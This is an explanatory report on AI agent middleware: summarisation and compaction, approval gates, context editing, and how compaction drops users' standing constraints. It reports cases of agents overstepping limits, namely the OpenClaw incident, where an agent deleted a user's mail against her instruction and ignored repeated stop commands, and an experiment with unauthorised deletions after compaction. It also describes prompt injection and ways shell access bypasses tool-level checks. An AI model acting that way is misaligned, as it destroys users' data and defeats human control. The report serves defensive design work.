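# Agent middleware for summarisation, human confirmation and context editing, and the risks of each design

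## The agent loop and the points where middleware acts

Agent middleware is software that runs between the steps of an AI agent. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. The record of this work soon grows too long for the model to read at once, and some actions, such as deleting a person's files, should not depend on the model's decision alone. Middleware lets developers handle such problems without rewriting the loop. It can shorten the record, remove old items from it, change the model's instructions, hide some of the available actions, or hold an action until a person approves it.

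These layers look much alike in code, and developers often install several together, but they can guarantee different things. Shortening the record changes only the text the model sees, whereas holding an action changes what the system does, whatever text the model produces. Much of the risk in agent middleware comes from relying on a change of text to block an action.

### How an agent works

*How Middleware Lets You Customize Your Agent Harness* (Runkle, 2026) describes the core of every agent as a language model that runs in a loop and calls tools. A tool is a function, such as a web search or a database query, that the surrounding program can run. This program, which Runkle calls the harness, also stores the history and sends text to the model. The model only produces output. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the function and gives its arguments.

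The context is all the text that the harness sends to the model at one step. It usually holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of earlier tool calls. The model carries nothing else over from one step to the next. The context has a maximum length, the context window, which developers count in tokens, or fragments of words. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, puts every message, file and command output into the context, and Anthropic warns that one debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens. Performance drops as the window fills, and the model may start to "forget" earlier instructions.

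As an example of the loop, a hypothetical mail assistant has four tools: `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `delete_mail` and `send_mail`. Its user asks it to find last year's newsletters and clear them out, but not to delete or send anything until the user confirms. The second instruction is a standing constraint, an instruction on how to act that stays in force for later steps. The first cycle runs as follows.

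1. The harness assembles the context from the system prompt, the descriptions of the four tools and the user's message.
2. The model responds with a tool call: `search_mail`, with the query "newsletter" and a range of dates.
3. The harness reads the call, runs the search on the mail server and gets back a list of, say, 212 messages.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the history.
5. The harness sends the longer history to the model, and the next step begins.

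At that next step the model might call `read_mail` to check whether a doubtful message is a newsletter. Later it might reply that it has found 212 newsletters and ask whether to delete them. This reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops. LangChain's *Overview* gives the general rule that an agent finishes when it calls no more tools. When the user answers "yes", the loop starts again with the whole history in the context, and the model calls `delete_mail`.

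Nothing in this loop required the assistant to wait. At the second step, the model could have called `delete_mail` instead of `read_mail`, and the harness would have run it, because the bare loop treats all tool calls alike. The user's rule existed only as a sentence in the context, next to a list of 212 newsletters.

### The six hooks

Middleware enters the agent loop through hooks, which are fixed points where the harness runs extra code. This report uses the hook names from LangChain, an open-source framework for building agents. *Custom middleware*, LangChain's guide for developers, describes six hooks.

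A hook can change either the agent's state or the model request. The state is the record that the harness keeps for the whole run. It contains the message history and any fields the developer adds, such as a count of model calls. The harness builds a model request from the state for each call to the model, and the request contains the messages, the system prompt, the tools and the choice of model. A change to the state persists, while a change to the request affects only that call and leaves the state unchanged.

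| Hook | When it runs | What it can read and change | Typical use |
| - | - | - | - |
| `before_agent` | Once, when a run starts | The state | Loading saved preferences, checking the input |
| `before_model` | Before each model call | The state, including the history; it can also end the run | Summarisation |
| `wrap_model_call` | Around each model call | The request (messages, system prompt, tools, model) and the response | Context editing, tool filtering, changed instructions |
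| `after_model` | After each response, before any tool runs | The state, including the new tool calls; it can also end the run | Approval by a person |
| `wrap_tool_call` | Around each tool call | The tool's name, arguments and result, and whether the tool runs | Approval call by call, blocking, logging |
| `after_agent` | Once, when a run ends | The state | Saving results, sending notifications |

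The four "before" and "after" hooks return changes, which the harness merges into the state. `before_model` and `after_model` can also redirect the loop. In one of LangChain's examples, a `before_model` hook ends the run once the history reaches 50 messages.

The two "wrap" hooks give the middleware more control. The harness passes the middleware the request and a handler, the function that performs the real call. The middleware normally calls the handler once, but it can also call it several times to retry after an error, or skip it. If it skips the handler for `delete_mail`, no mail is deleted, and the model receives whatever message the middleware returns in place of a result.

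The designs use different hooks because they need different capabilities. Summarisation, in which a model writes a summary to replace the older history, uses `before_model`. In the LangChain version that Runkle describes, once the history passes a set number of tokens, the middleware summarises it before the model sees it. Because `before_model` can alter the state, the summary can permanently replace the old messages, and later steps start from it.

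Context editing removes items by rule, without summarising them. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware*, a catalogue of ready-made layers, describes a context-editing layer that replaces older tool results with a short placeholder once the conversation grows too long. The layer acts in `wrap_model_call`, according to an index of LangChain's source code by Supermodel Tools. An edit made there can leave the stored history unchanged, so the list of 212 newsletters might disappear from the text the model reads while the harness keeps a copy.

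Tool filtering uses the same hook, since the list of tools is part of the request. LangChain offers a layer that uses a small, fast model to select the tools relevant to the user's query and passes only those to the main model. If the user wanted to find a receipt, the main model would receive only `search_mail` and `read_mail`. The system prompt is also part of the request, so middleware can use this hook to rewrite it before every call.

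An approval gate is code that holds a tool call until a person decides on it. According to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the gate runs by default in `after_model`, where it checks the tool calls in the model's response against the developer's list and pauses the agent if any of them needs a decision. In a newer mode, which LangChain plans to make the default, the `after_model` hook does nothing and any pause happens in `wrap_tool_call`, separately for each call. Both hooks let the gate act after the model has proposed a specific call and before the call runs, so the reviewer can see the action and still stop it. LangChain's catalogue gives the example of a mail agent, much like the one above, that needs a decision to send mail but not to read it.

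Nothing prevents a developer from putting several layers on one hook, in which case the order in which they run starts to matter.

### Origin, and the same layers under other names

LangChain's *Agent Middleware* (2025) announced the design on 8 September, alongside the alpha release of version 1.0 of the company's framework. LangChain had offered a plain agent loop since November 2022, but it conceded that developers tended to replace the loop with their own code once a project became complicated. It said the framework gave them too little control over the context, which determines the model's output. LangChain had tried to give developers more control by letting them supply a function to build the prompt, a step before the model call (useful for summarising long conversations) and a step after it (useful for human approval). As it added more of these options, they came to depend on one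 another and were hard to combine.

Middleware bundled them into units that a developer could stack. LangChain modelled the design on web servers, where a request passes through a series of layers on the way in and back through them in reverse order on the way out. The alpha had three hooks: `before_model`, `after_model` and `modify_model_request`. The last of these changed the tools, prompt or messages for a single request. The alpha also came with ready-made layers for summarisation, human approval and prompt caching, which saves money by reusing text that the model has already processed. Summarisation and approval were therefore among the first uses of agent middleware, although LangChain had offered both as separate options before it used that name. By March 2026, when Runkle described the six hooks, `wrap_model_call` had replaced `modify_model_request`.

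Other frameworks place hooks at nearly the same points in the loop. *Announcing Genkit Middleware* (Gill, 2026) describes three layers of hooks in Google's Genkit: "Generate" runs once per turn of the loop, "Model" once per model call and "Tool" once per tool execution. Gill assigns human approval to the Tool layer. Eino, an agent framework from the open-source project CloudWeGo, is even closer to LangChain. The methods in CloudWeGo's *v0.8.*-adk middlewares* include `BeforeAgent`, `BeforeModelRewriteState`, `AfterModelRewriteState`, `WrapModel` and `WrapInvokableToolCall`, and the release adds middleware for summarisation, clearing old tool results and searching among tools.

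Claude Code uses the word "hook" for the extra code itself. Anthropic names its events after what is happening in the session, such as `SessionStart`, `PreToolUse`, `PostToolUse` and `Stop`. A hook is usually a separate shell command that receives the details of the event. A `PreToolUse` command that exits with code 2 blocks the tool call, as does a `wrap_tool_call` layer that never calls its handler.

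### Training, prompts and operating-system permissions

Middleware is one of several ways to steer an agent and is easily confused with the others. Training changes the model's parameters, and so changes how likely the model is to ask before deleting something, whichever program it runs in. Middleware leaves the parameters unchanged, so the same model can run with an approval gate in one company's harness and without one in another's. Middleware can even swap one model for another in the middle of a task. Runkle expects models to take over some of what middleware does now, including summarisation and tool selection, but expects strict policy enforcement to stay in the harness.

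Middleware is code that the harness runs. It can rewrite the system prompt, but the prompt is still only text that the model reads.

Operating-system permissions apply outside the harness and determine which files and network addresses any running program can reach. Middleware acts only on what passes through the agent's loop, so it can miss some of what the agent does. The University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code users says that the agent can reach a file in two ways: through the built-in file tools, which run inside Claude Code, or through shell commands, which start other programs. A control on one does not automatically cover the other. Similarly, according to Anthropic's own guide, a hook that runs only on the file-editing tools misses changes the agent makes with a shell command.

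The mail assistant would have the same gap if its developer gave it a shell and left the mail password where a script could read it. A gate on `delete_mail` would then cover only one way of deleting mail. A limit outside the harness, such as an account credential that allows reading but forbids deletion, would close the gap. Lecture slides from UT Austin pose two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?". The operating system can limit what the agent touches with a boundary that holds even when the agent is mistaken about what it is doing. Middleware is better suited to determining when the agent must ask, and it can restrict what the agent touches only when the agent acts through its tools.

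### Advisory and enforced rules

A rule is advisory if it is text that the model reads, and enforced if code outside the model applies it. If the forbidden action can still go ahead when the model ignores the rule or never sees it, the rule is advisory.

A prompt that tells the mail assistant to ask first is advisory by this test. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says an instruction is "the wrong tool" for something that absolutely must not happen. Claude follows such instructions most of the time, Anthropic writes, but it can fail to do so under pressure, in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or after reading a file that contains a prompt injection, which is text planted to redirect the model. Prompt injection is an acute danger for a mail assistant because strangers write much of what it reads. The instruction can also drop out of the context when the harness shortens the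 history. An agent that lost such an instruction this way went on to delete mail from its user's real inbox.

The harness enforces a gate on `delete_mail` by comparing the name of the requested tool with a list. If the name is there, the function waits for a person to decide. The result is the same whether the model still has the user's rule in its context, has lost it, or has produced a reason to set it aside. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code's permission rules and says that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but don't affect what Claude Code allows. Runkle applies the point to the American law on the privacy of health data: "You can't prompt your way to HIPAA compliance."

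However, the code enforces only what it tests for, and that test may be narrower than the rule the user had in mind. LangChain's approval gate automatically approves any tool without an entry in its list, according to the reference page *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*. A developer who lists `delete_mail` but forgets `send_mail` has enforced only half of the user's instruction. Genkit's approval layer instead pauses for any tool that is not on a list of allowed ones, so a forgotten entry leads to an extra question for the user rather than an unwanted message.

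The code may also test only a proxy for what matters. Gill's sample filter, meant to stop a customer-support agent from mentioning competitors, rejects any response that contains one of a few listed terms. A response that describes a competitor without using a listed term would pass. The enforcing code can also fail. If a blocking script in Claude Code crashes with an exit code other than 2, the action goes ahead in most cases, unless the developer has set the hook to block on failure.

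Middleware does not always enforce the rules it carries. A layer that inserts "ask before deleting" into the system prompt before every model call is ordinary code that the model cannot switch off, but the model may still ignore the instruction. Summarisation and context editing also act only on text. Tool filtering is harder to classify. LangChain lists permission control among its benefits, and when a Claude Code user denies a whole tool, Claude can no longer call it. But a filter that hides a tool's description enforces a restriction only if the harness also refuses to run the tool.

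Some gates use a model to decide whether a tool call should run. LangChain has one in beta, called auto mode. Before each call to a tool that the developer has listed, a second model, the decision model, estimates the probability that the call is risky or that the user did not authorise it. If the probability is 0.5 or higher, the middleware blocks the call and sends the agent an error message; otherwise, the tool runs. Claude Code also has a feature called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each tool call for destructive actions such as mass file deletion. In August 2026 the feature became the default on several subscription plans, where, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier replaces permission prompts.

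Such a gate falls between advisory and enforced. If the mail assistant's model ignores the user and calls `delete_mail`, it cannot skip the review. But the outcome depends on the review's score, which is not fixed in code. The harness blocks the deletion at 0.6 and carries it out at 0.4. Anthropic acknowledges the same split in its hooks, which all fire deterministically, although some types leave the outcome to Claude's judgement.

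This is still safer than a prompt, because two models now have to go wrong before any harm follows. The gain is smaller if both go wrong for the same reason. To judge whether the user authorised a deletion, the reviewing model needs to know what the user said. If it reads a history in which a summary has dropped the instruction to wait for confirmation, it may approve the deletion for the same reason the first model attempted it. A gate that lists `delete_mail` by name guarantees a pause even if that instruction is lost, and leaves the decision to a person, who may decide badly.

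## Summarisation: how a summary replaces the history

As the history nears the length of the context window, most agents replace the older part with something shorter, usually a summary. Developers call this step compaction. When a harness loses an instruction, it is usually during this step. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor, OpenHands and OpenCode among the coding agents that mostly use summaries.

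### The algorithm

Let *H* be the history, *L* the length of the context window in tokens, and α a fraction the developer chooses. The compactor *C* is whatever turns old messages into a summary. Before each model call, the middleware does the following.

1. It counts the tokens in *H*.
2. It compares the count with the trigger. If length(*H*) is below α × *L*, it leaves the history alone and the model call goes ahead.
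3. If length(*H*) ≥ α × *L*, it splits *H* into an older part *O* and a recent part *R*.
4. It runs the compactor on the older part to get a summary, *S* = *C*(*O*).
5. It replaces *H* with *S* followed by *R*.
6. The loop continues from the shorter history.

Suppose the mail assistant's model has a window of 128,000 tokens and the developer sets α to 0.8, so compaction triggers at 102,400 tokens. After the assistant has opened a few dozen doubtful messages, the history reaches 104,000 tokens. The middleware keeps the last 20 messages, which total 16,000 tokens, and sends the other 88,000 tokens to the compactor. If the summary is 2,000 tokens long, the new history is 18,000 tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the next compaction comes about 85 steps later. The user's first message, which told the assistant to wait for confirmation, was in the summarised part, so the model now has that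 instruction only if the summary restates it.

Exact token counting is slow, so many middleware layers estimate. CloudWeGo's *Summarization* describes a default counter that takes the total from the model's last reply and adds one token for every four characters added since. It recommends a more precise counter for production. According to LangChain's *SummarizationMiddleware*, the split between summarised and kept messages never separates a tool call from its result. LangChain keeps the last 20 messages by default, but this doesn't limit their size. Twenty e-mails of 6,000 tokens each would fill 120,000 tokens, and the shortened history would still be over the limit that triggers summarisation. A developer can avoid this by setting the amount to keep in tokens or as a fraction of the context window.

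The compactor may not process everything it replaces, either. LangChain's middleware can trim the old messages before summarising them, and in a JavaScript version the default limit is 4,000 tokens. Under that limit, at least 84,000 of the 88,000 old tokens in the example would be removed from the context without being passed to the summariser. If the summary call itself fails, LangChain makes up to three attempts and then raises the error rather than returning a made-up summary.

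In *Automatic context compaction*, Navid (2025) ran the procedure on a customer-service agent with five support tickets. Without compaction, the input grew from 1,732 tokens on the first call to 10,642 on the seventeenth. The harness resends the history on every call, so the whole run used 109,269 input tokens. Navid then repeated the task with a deliberately low trigger of 5,000 tokens. After two tickets, Anthropic's API replaced 15 messages with one summary, keeping no recent messages word for word, and the input fell from 5,026 tokens to 2,087. The summary covered the task, the two finished tickets, the next step and some notes on the tools.

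Two tickets later, the agent compacted again, from the first summary and the messages since. The second summary omitted two details that the first had included, the tracking number that one customer reported as invalid and the names of the two products in another customer's mix-up. Those tickets were closed, so the loss did no harm here, but no later summary could recover the details.

### Default triggers

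Summarisation can start when the history reaches a set fraction of the context window or a fixed number of tokens. The table lists the defaults documented by LangChain, CloudWeGo, OpenAI, Anthropic (*Compaction*, May 2026 version), Docker (*Managing Context & Compaction*) and the UK AI Security Institute (*Compaction*, for its testing tool Inspect).

| System | Default trigger |
| - | - |
| LangChain | None; the developer must set one (80% of the window in one example) |
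| Deep Agents, from LangChain | A fraction of the window where the model's limit is known (85% in one example) |
| Anthropic, automatic compaction | 150,000 tokens, and never below 50,000 |
| OpenAI | The developer sets it (200,000 tokens in one example) |
| Eino, from CloudWeGo | 160,000 tokens, meant for a 200,000-token window |
| Inspect, from UK AISI | 90% of the window |
| Docker Agent, from Docker | 90% of the window |

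Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends using a newer form wherever it is available. In this form, the developer's code decides when to request a summary, and there is no trigger.

All these triggers fire before the history reaches the limit, partly because the model that writes the summary has to read that history too. OpenAI, for instance, requires that the history a developer sends to its separate compaction service still fit in the window. Models also become less able to use long inputs well before the window is full. But triggering earlier causes more compactions, and each one can lose information.

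Most sessions never reach the trigger. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* analyses 8,058 recorded coding sessions and finds at least one compaction in 4.4% of those with Claude and 17.4% of those with Codex. The Codex sessions that compacted averaged about four compactions each, and the top 1% had 37 or more. The count includes only drops of at least 64,000 tokens, so it misses smaller compactions. Of the compactions it found, 79% came straight after a tool result, in the middle of the agent's work, when the user may not have been watching.

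### What the default prompts request

Default summarisation prompts differ in what they tell the model to include. Anthropic's calls for anything that would help the model continue the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention the user's instructions. LangChain's is a template with sections for the user's main goal, important decisions and the reasons behind them, and files the agent has created or changed. The model must write "None" where it has nothing to report. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used in OpenCode covers similar information and includes a request for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but their models still dropped constraints.

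Developers can write their own summarisation prompt, but at Anthropic it completely replaces the default. One of Anthropic's example prompts contains only an instruction to preserve code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who copied it for the mail assistant would no longer be asking the model to include the next steps, and would not be asking for the rule about confirmation either.

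CloudWeGo's Eino relies less on the summariser's judgement. After the model writes its summary, Eino's code replaces the section on user messages with the most recent original messages, up to a third of the token count that triggers summarisation (about 53,000 tokens by default). The mail user's instruction would be kept word for word until newer messages filled that limit.

Anthropic returns a summary in ordinary language, which the developer can check. OpenAI instead returns an encrypted item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer passes this item back with the next request but cannot read it to see whether an instruction is still there.

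### Truncation, cheaper summarisers and saved copies

The simplest alternative to a summary is recency truncation, in which the harness drops the oldest messages. This is the default in the compaction package from TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web developers, and the package leaves a short marker where the messages were. Truncation needs no extra model call, and its losses are predictable. But the user often sets the task in the oldest message, so a harness that truncates needs to protect that message.

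In self-summarisation, the model that does the work also writes the summary. The summary tends to reflect what the model was doing, but an expensive model has to read a long history and write a long summary. A developer can have a cheaper model write the summary instead. In one of LangChain's examples, GPT-6 Sol runs the agent and GPT-6 Luna writes the summaries.

Saving the old messages to disk makes the loss reversible, at least in principle. Deep Agents, LangChain's package for long-running agents, writes them to a file before the summary replaces them and puts the file's path in the summary so that the agent can open it later. LangChain says its standard middleware "drops evicted messages with no recovery path". But a copy helps only if the model opens it, and an agent whose summary doesn't mention a rule about deletion has little reason to search an old transcript for one. Any text it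 reads back also takes up context again.

### Overwriting the history or changing only the request

LangChain's standard middleware overwrites the stored history in `before_model`, leaving only the summary and the recent messages. Its Deep Agents layer keeps the full list of messages in the state, stores the summary in a separate field and uses `wrap_model_call` to swap it into each request.

The main model reads the same text whether the middleware overwrites the state or leaves it intact, so it is just as likely to miss a lost instruction. But an overwrite affects everything else that uses the state. A developer investigating an unwanted deletion, or a later layer checking the history for the user's permission, would find a summary instead of the user's original instruction.

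A harness that keeps the full history could also write a fresh summary from it before every call, instead of building each summary on the last. Hardly anyone does this because it is expensive and slow, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). At the prices for Claude Fable 5, reading an 800,000-token history costs $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary costs $5 and would take about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore carry the old summary forward even when the full record is in storage.

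### How much a summary has to lose

A summariser has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues treat this as a game in which the history is a set of items, such as error messages, decisions or instructions. The summariser reads them and produces a message of at most *B* bits. The model then receives a question and must answer it from that message alone.

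They define two kinds of compactor. Selection, such as truncation, keeps some of the items at full size. Generation can produce any message that fits in *B* bits, including a summary by a language model. Selection is a special case of generation.

Their main theorem connects generation with a standard problem in computer science. Alice holds some data, Bob holds a question about it, and Alice may send Bob one message. The one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer with an error of at most ε. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the smallest *B* with which a generating compactor can reach the same error. The proof is short because the two problems are the same. Alice's message is the summary and Bob answers from it, so any pair of rules for writing and using summaries produces the same errors in both settings. Known limits on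 communication therefore also apply to summaries.

For example, suppose an agent has listed the *N* software packages that a project depends on, and the user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because that list could name any package, the agent can answer every such question correctly from the summary only if the summary determines the project's packages exactly. If there are *U* possible packages, this takes at least *N* × log₂(*U*/*N*) bits, however good the model is. When *U* is much larger than *N*, that is about as many bits as the original list takes.

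The theory also shows that rewriting can beat selection. Suppose the history contains some of *n* possible items, each of which takes log₂ *n* bits to write down, and the summary must record which ones. Rewriting can do this in *n* bits, with a 1 for each possible item that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Selection needs room for all *n* items, which take *n* × log₂ *n* bits, because with less room some different histories would be reduced to the same items. With 1,024 possible items, rewriting needs 1,024 bits and selection needs 10,240.

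These results rest on several assumptions:

- The history goes through a single compaction. Further compactions can only discard more, so whatever is impossible after one is impossible after many. How quickly errors build up is an open problem.
- The compactor does not know the question, and whoever picks the question has not seen the summary. The theorem does not cover an attacker who reads the summary and asks about what is missing.
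- The theorem concerns information and ignores computation. A lower limit binds every summariser, but the existence of a short enough message does not mean that a language model could write it or read it.
- The answer has to come from the summary. An agent that can reopen a file is playing an easier game.

Tirmazi and colleagues tested how close a real system comes to the limit. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context of Claude Opus 4.8, ran Anthropic's compaction service and then asked whether certain addresses had been on the list. They told the service beforehand that only questions of this kind would follow. In three runs, it wrote summaries of about 1,800 characters, and the model answered wrongly 51%, 54% and 56% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it was wrong 2% of the time. A Bloom filter is a standard data structure that records membership compactly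 but gives some false positives. One the same size as the summaries would have been wrong about a third of the time.

The summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal, and left out nearly all the individual entries. This result comes from one service on one unusual task, and few users need an agent to remember 15,000 strings. But the mail assistant could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Its summary might record that it found 212 newsletters but not which messages they were.

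### Effects on task performance

The mail assistant could run its search again, and that ability goes a long way towards explaining why compaction does so little damage in tests. Salle and colleagues compared five methods inside one harness, OpenCode:

- **Self-summarisation**, the baseline, in which the working model's summary replaces the whole history.
- **Pruning**, which replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder, keeps about 40,000 tokens of recent ones, and falls back on self-summarisation when needed.
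- **A saved copy**, which adds a file with the full history to the baseline.
- **Reasoning removal**, which deletes the model's reasoning from all but the last ten turns before it writes the summary.
- **A smaller summariser**, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of the working model.

The experiments used three benchmarks with tasks that run for hours. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex has one of 400,000. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely filled enough context to need compaction, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

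Salle and colleagues first varied the trigger from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, using self-summarisation throughout. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, each compacted at most twice. The scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest trigger and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, but its ProgramBench score stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

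They then fixed the trigger at 160,000 tokens and compared the methods. No method beat self-summarisation by more than the margin of error on any benchmark. The clear losses were on PaperBench:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| - | - | - | - |
| Self-summarisation | Baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Pruning | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | Close to baseline |
| Saved copy | Close to baseline | Close to baseline | About 0.24 |
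| Reasoning removal | No drop | 0.43 | No drop |
| Smaller summariser | Close to baseline | 0.43 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.3-Codex lost 20 points, the largest drop, when Haiku summarised for it. Haiku's summaries didn't measurably lower Opus 4.6's score, perhaps because Anthropic makes both models. A developer who tests a cheap summariser with one model therefore can't assume it will work with another. The saved copy didn't improve any model's score, although it is the only one of the five methods that preserves everything.

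These are small samples. Each PaperBench score comes from two runs on each of three papers, so the tests could easily have missed a modest advantage for one method. For the two models with large windows, compaction was triggered at only 16% to 38% of the window, far below the usual 90% or so. The results are good evidence that those models can withstand frequent compaction, but they don't show what happens when compaction waits until the window is nearly full.

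The reason GPT-5.3-Codex did worse is also unclear. Its scores fell in runs with more than about eight compactions, while GPT-5.4's held up even after 16. But some of the runs with the most compactions were long because the agent kept repeating the same checks, so poor performance may lead to more compactions as well as result from them. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that training with longer windows may have given them more practice at continuing from a summary, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

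They attribute the small overall effect to progress being saved in files. The goal in these benchmarks never changes, and after a compaction the agent can read its own code on disk to recover most of what the summary left out. The steady ProgramBench scores of GPT-5.3-Codex fit this explanation, since nearly all the work in that benchmark is in files.

Salle and colleagues contrast two results from earlier work by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab. An agent built on GPT-5 with compaction scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding a few facts in a large set of documents, but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

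Most of the mail assistant's job can survive details being lost in a summary, because the newsletters stay on the server and the assistant can search for them again after any number of compactions. But the user's instruction to wait for confirmation is not on the server or in any file the assistant would normally open, so the assistant probably can't recover it if a summary leaves it out.

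## How standing constraints are lost in summaries

A summary of the mail assistant's work can keep the goal of clearing out last year's newsletters but omit the condition that the user must confirm first. The assistant then continues the right task in a way the user has forbidden, and nothing in its context shows that a condition is missing.

### What counts as a standing constraint

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, call such a condition a side constraint, which they define as a user requirement or preference that governs how the system carries out a task and still applies to later responses or actions in the session. Removing it leaves the goal unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable or preferred. It stays in force until the user changes or withdraws it or its scope ends.

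The instruction to wait for confirmation fits this definition. Without it, the assistant would still have to clear out the newsletters, but it could delete them straight away. The words "last year's" do not fit, because removing them would change the task. The boundary is not always so clear, and studies that draw it in different places report very different rates of loss.

Wang and colleagues distinguish five types of constraint:

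| Type | What it limits | Example |
| - | - | - |
| Action | What the system may do | Draft e-mails, but let the user send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass to a tool | Keep the user's phone number out of files |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before every answer |
| Preference | Which of several equally good options it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the response | Reply only in bullet points |

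*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) studies a broader class of standing constraints that includes company policies, which an agent may get from a document or a memory file instead of from the user.

After a compaction, researchers measure retention (whether the constraint is still in the context) and compliance (whether the agent obeys it). An agent can lose a constraint and still never break it, because the occasion doesn't arise or because it would have behaved that way anyway. It can also break a constraint that is still in its context.

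### The OpenClaw inbox incident

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described how OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent she was running on a Mac mini, had started deleting mail from her inbox against her instructions. According to Willison (2026), who reproduces her posts, she had asked it to check the inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete, but added "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

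On the real inbox, the agent ran shell commands to find and delete old messages. A comment in one of the commands began with "Nuclear option". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the agent's processes.

Yue attributed the incident to compaction, writing that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction" and that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. In *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok*, TechCrunch says it could not independently verify what happened and suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all the "be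 proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed something.

Reports of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while an AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says hundreds of messages were lost. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" mail. The loss of the original instruction also does not explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop.

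Her instruction had existed only in the chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. After the incident, the agent wrote the instruction into a memory file, whose contents survive compaction.

### A controlled version of the incident

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a mailbox of 460 messages, most of them from the public archive of Enron's e-mail. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working `delete_email` tool with no approval gate.

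The mailbox held about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000. The same model wrote the summary, using the prompt that OpenClaw takes from Pi, an open-source coding agent. Wang and colleagues ran the task as far as the summary 20 times, then continued from each summary five times, with a different neutral phrase each time, such as "Keep going". This gave 100 sessions.

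The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without permission in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the first message after compaction repeated the user's rule, the agent deleted mail without permission in 13 sessions. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional mail and spam, and the agent then deleted ten messages.

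Pi's prompt has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, yet only 5 of the 20 summaries included the rule, so it was present in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%).

This evidence is weaker than 100 sessions would suggest, because the sessions share 20 starting points and the zero before compaction comes from only 20 separate runs. Even if the agent broke the rule in 14% of such runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no violations in 20. The experiment also had no group that continued past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so session length could explain part of the rise. The difference between 37% and 8% is better evidence because all the sessions compared had gone through a compaction, but it depends on only five summaries that kept the rule.

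### How often summaries keep a constraint

The inbox experiment used one rule and one model. Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT to measure the loss more widely.

1. They took a history of about 100,000 tokens from one of three settings: agents using tools, agents doing long research tasks, or people chatting with ChatGPT.
2. They added one of 15 constraints to the user's first message.
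3. They compacted the history.
4. They asked GPT-5.4 whether the result still contained the constraint as an instruction, in any wording. On a sample of 50, GPT-5.4 agreed with a human annotator every time.
5. They gave the compacted history to another model with a request that tested the constraint, and had it choose between a response that complied and one that did not.

Each method was tested on 750 cases per setting, combining 50 histories with 15 constraints, except that GPT-5.4-mini was tested on 300 cases per setting, with longer histories of about 220,000 tokens. The table gives the share of constraints that survived.

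| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
| - | - | - | - |
| Keeping only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
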